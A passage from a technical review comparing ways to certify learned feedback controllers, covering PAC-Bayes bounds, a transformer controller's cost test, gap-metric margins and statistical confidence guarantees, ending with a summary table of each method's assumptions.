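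The proof also assumes that the disturbances have finite total energy. This assumption excludes random noise that continues forever, but it suits the task with two robots in a narrow passage, where only the starting state is random. In the 2024 version, the PAC-Bayes method barely reduced collisions. The new version used 32 sampled starting states and two network architectures. Ordinary training led to collision rates of 5.3% and 4.6% on new runs, compared with 0.65% to 0.91% for the PAC-Bayes controllers. For the first architecture, the results of ordinary training varied so much between repetitions that the comparison is uncertain, but for the second the improvement is clear.

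The remaining collisions don't contradict the stability proof, because two simulated robots that collide on the way and then settle at their targets still form a stable closed loop. Any limit on collisions has to come from the statistical part, and the PAC-Bayes bound in this task is weak. With 32 samples, its margin is at least 0.19 on a compressed cost between 0 and 1, while the actual cost of the PAC-Bayes controllers was only 0.07 to 0.09. The computed bound was initially above 1 for up to 128 samples, so it excluded no possible cost. Boroujeni and colleagues brought it below 1 by using part of the data to learn a better prior.

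A held-out test measures collisions directly. If 4 of 500 new runs had a collision, the test would give R ≤ 1.8% at 95% confidence. The stability proof would still hold for every run, including runs unlike those in the test.

The transformer of Bin Mohaya and colleagues combines a different kind of proof with a test that they model on the one by Hertneck and colleagues. They use an exact formula for the cost of a linear plant without disturbances. Let e(t) be the difference between the network's command and the optimal one. After τ steps,

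> cost = optimal cost − cost still to come + Σ e(t)ᵀ W e(t),

where W is a known matrix and the "cost still to come" is what the optimal controller would need from the current state. The formula holds for any sequence of commands, good or bad. The sum therefore gives an upper limit on how far a run's cost exceeds the optimum, and it can only grow with time, so a limit that holds at step 500 also holds at every earlier step.

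The threshold for each plant was the highest relative excess among 200 calibration runs. It was below 1% for nine of the 28 plants and below 10% for 20 of them. Requiring all 28 certificates to hold simultaneously with 95% confidence raises the highest bound on the probability of exceeding a threshold from 3.1% to 3.8%.

The formula also allows a guarantee beyond the 500 simulated steps. If the optimal linear controller takes over at any point during those steps, the total cost over unlimited time stays below the certified limit in every run that meets the threshold. But the takeover requires a model of the plant, which the transformer does not use. It works only from recent states and the cost weights.

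The worst-case theorem about a region that the state never leaves is much less useful. It bounds the network's error by the largest possible network output plus the largest optimal command in the region, and a controller that does nothing would also satisfy that bound. If the theorem's conditions held for an inverted pendulum, the pendulum would therefore stay up without any control. The conditions can't be met for any plant that is unstable on its own, though they may be met for stable plants.

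Bin Mohaya and colleagues tested such regions by simulation, for four plants with two states each, instead of working out the theorem's constants. In 1,000 runs per plant, no run that started inside the region left it during the 500 steps. At most five runs per plant started outside and counted as failures, which bounds the failure probability at 1.1%. This is an ordinary statistical certificate, so in this case there is no worst-case proof that runs with the transformer stay in the region.

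### Measuring how far plants lie from the model

The four combinations so far assume either one fixed plant or a known model for each run. A manufacturer, however, makes many devices that all differ slightly. Renganathan measures these differences with the gap metric and uses the theorem that a controller with margin b stabilises every linear plant whose gap from the nominal plant is below b.

His main example has the nominal plant ẋ = −x + u with measurement y = x, and the controller u = −y, which has a margin of 0.71. He drew 10,000 plants with normally distributed changes θ₁ and θ₂:

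> ẋ = (−1 + θ₁)x + u, y = (1 + θ₂)x.

The mean of θ₁ is 0.5 and that of θ₂ is −0.25, both with a standard deviation of 0.25. There are three ways to estimate how many of these plants the controller stabilises:

| Method | Share of stable closed loops |
|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 99.98% |
| Share of sampled plants within the gap margin | 97.8% |
| Formula for normally distributed parameters | at least 55.6% |

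The exact probability of stability is easy to calculate here because the closed loop, ẋ = (−2 + θ₁ − θ₂)x, fails only if θ₁ − θ₂ reaches 2, which is 3.5 standard deviations above its mean. The gap margin gives a probability about two percentage points lower because it excludes almost all plants that are unstable without control (θ₁ > 1), although this controller stabilises most of them.

The formula loses far more because it uses only the mean gap and a constant L, which limits how fast the gap changes with the parameters. An L that is too low makes the formula wrong, not just cautious. In a second simulation with the same family of plants, Renganathan estimated L from samples as 0.53. With that value, the formula would have guaranteed at least 99.0% within the margin in the first simulation, where only 97.8% were. The true L must be at least 0.71, since the gap rises from 0 to 0.71 as θ₁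 goes from 0 to 1 with θ₂ fixed at 0.

Counting the sampled plants that lie outside the margin requires neither L nor a normal distribution. In the simulation, about 223 of 10,000 did, so the exact binomial bound limits the share of such plants in the whole distribution to 2.5% at 95% confidence. Renganathan also connects the gap to the scenario approach, for use when the distribution is unknown and only independent samples are available.

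An engineer could get an even better figure by testing the closed loop of each sampled plant directly, but that figure would cover only the controller tested. The gap doesn't depend on the controller. Suppose a manufacturer fixes the nominal model, then measures 300 devices and finds that the largest gap is 0.5. With 95% confidence, at most 1% of new devices have a larger gap, so every linear controller with a margin above 0.5 stabilises at least 99% of new devices. This holds even for a controller tuned on the same 300 devices, and it requires neither a union bound nor a separate test set.

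The margin also allows for measurement error. Gaps obey the triangle inequality, so if a device has a measured gap of 0.3 and the measurement is off by at most 0.1, its true gap is at most 0.4. A controller with a margin of 0.5 then has a worst-case guarantee for that device. However, the theorem applies only to linear plants and controllers, so it doesn't cover a neural network.

### Which part still depends on the data

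| Combination | Proved for all cases | Holds with confidence 1−δ | Remaining assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned set with robust design | Stability and performance for every plant in the set | The set contains the real plant | The limit B is right, the noise is independent, the plant doesn't change |
| Imitated predictive controller | Safety while every command is within η of the original | At least 99% of runs stay within η | Exact model, no other disturbances, starting states as sampled |
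| Stability by construction with PAC-Bayes | Stability for all network weights | A limit on the mean compressed cost | Exact model, disturbances with finite energy and distributed as sampled |
| Transformer with cost test | The formula for excess cost | A limit on how often the excess exceeds a threshold in 500 steps | Linear plants without disturbances, distributed as sampled |
| Gap with robust margin | Stability for every linear plant within the margin | A limit on the share of plants outside the margin | Linear plants and controllers, new plants distributed as sampled |

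If a learned set contains the plant and the other assumptions hold, no run fails. Even when the other certificates hold, some allow a share ε of runs or devices to violate the certified property, and the rest bound only an average cost. These certificates also depend on the sampling distribution, though the controller of Boroujeni and colleagues stays stable under any disturbance with finite energy.

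Learning the set is also the only one of these methods that can reach very small probabilities without a huge number of test runs. In the scalar example, a set learned from 100 readings has δ = 10⁻⁹ if it extends 0.31 on each side of their average. Certifying R ≤ 10⁻⁹ by testing takes billions of runs.

The saving comes from assuming that the noise is normally distributed out to six standard deviations, which 100 readings can't confirm. If occasional sensor faults produce much larger errors, the true δ may be millions of times higher. A physical limit on the noise is a better basis. Fiedler and colleagues note that other learning methods derive error bounds from such a limit without assuming any distribution. If the limit and the model's other assumptions are correct, the set is certain to contain the plant, and the guarantee no longer includes δ.
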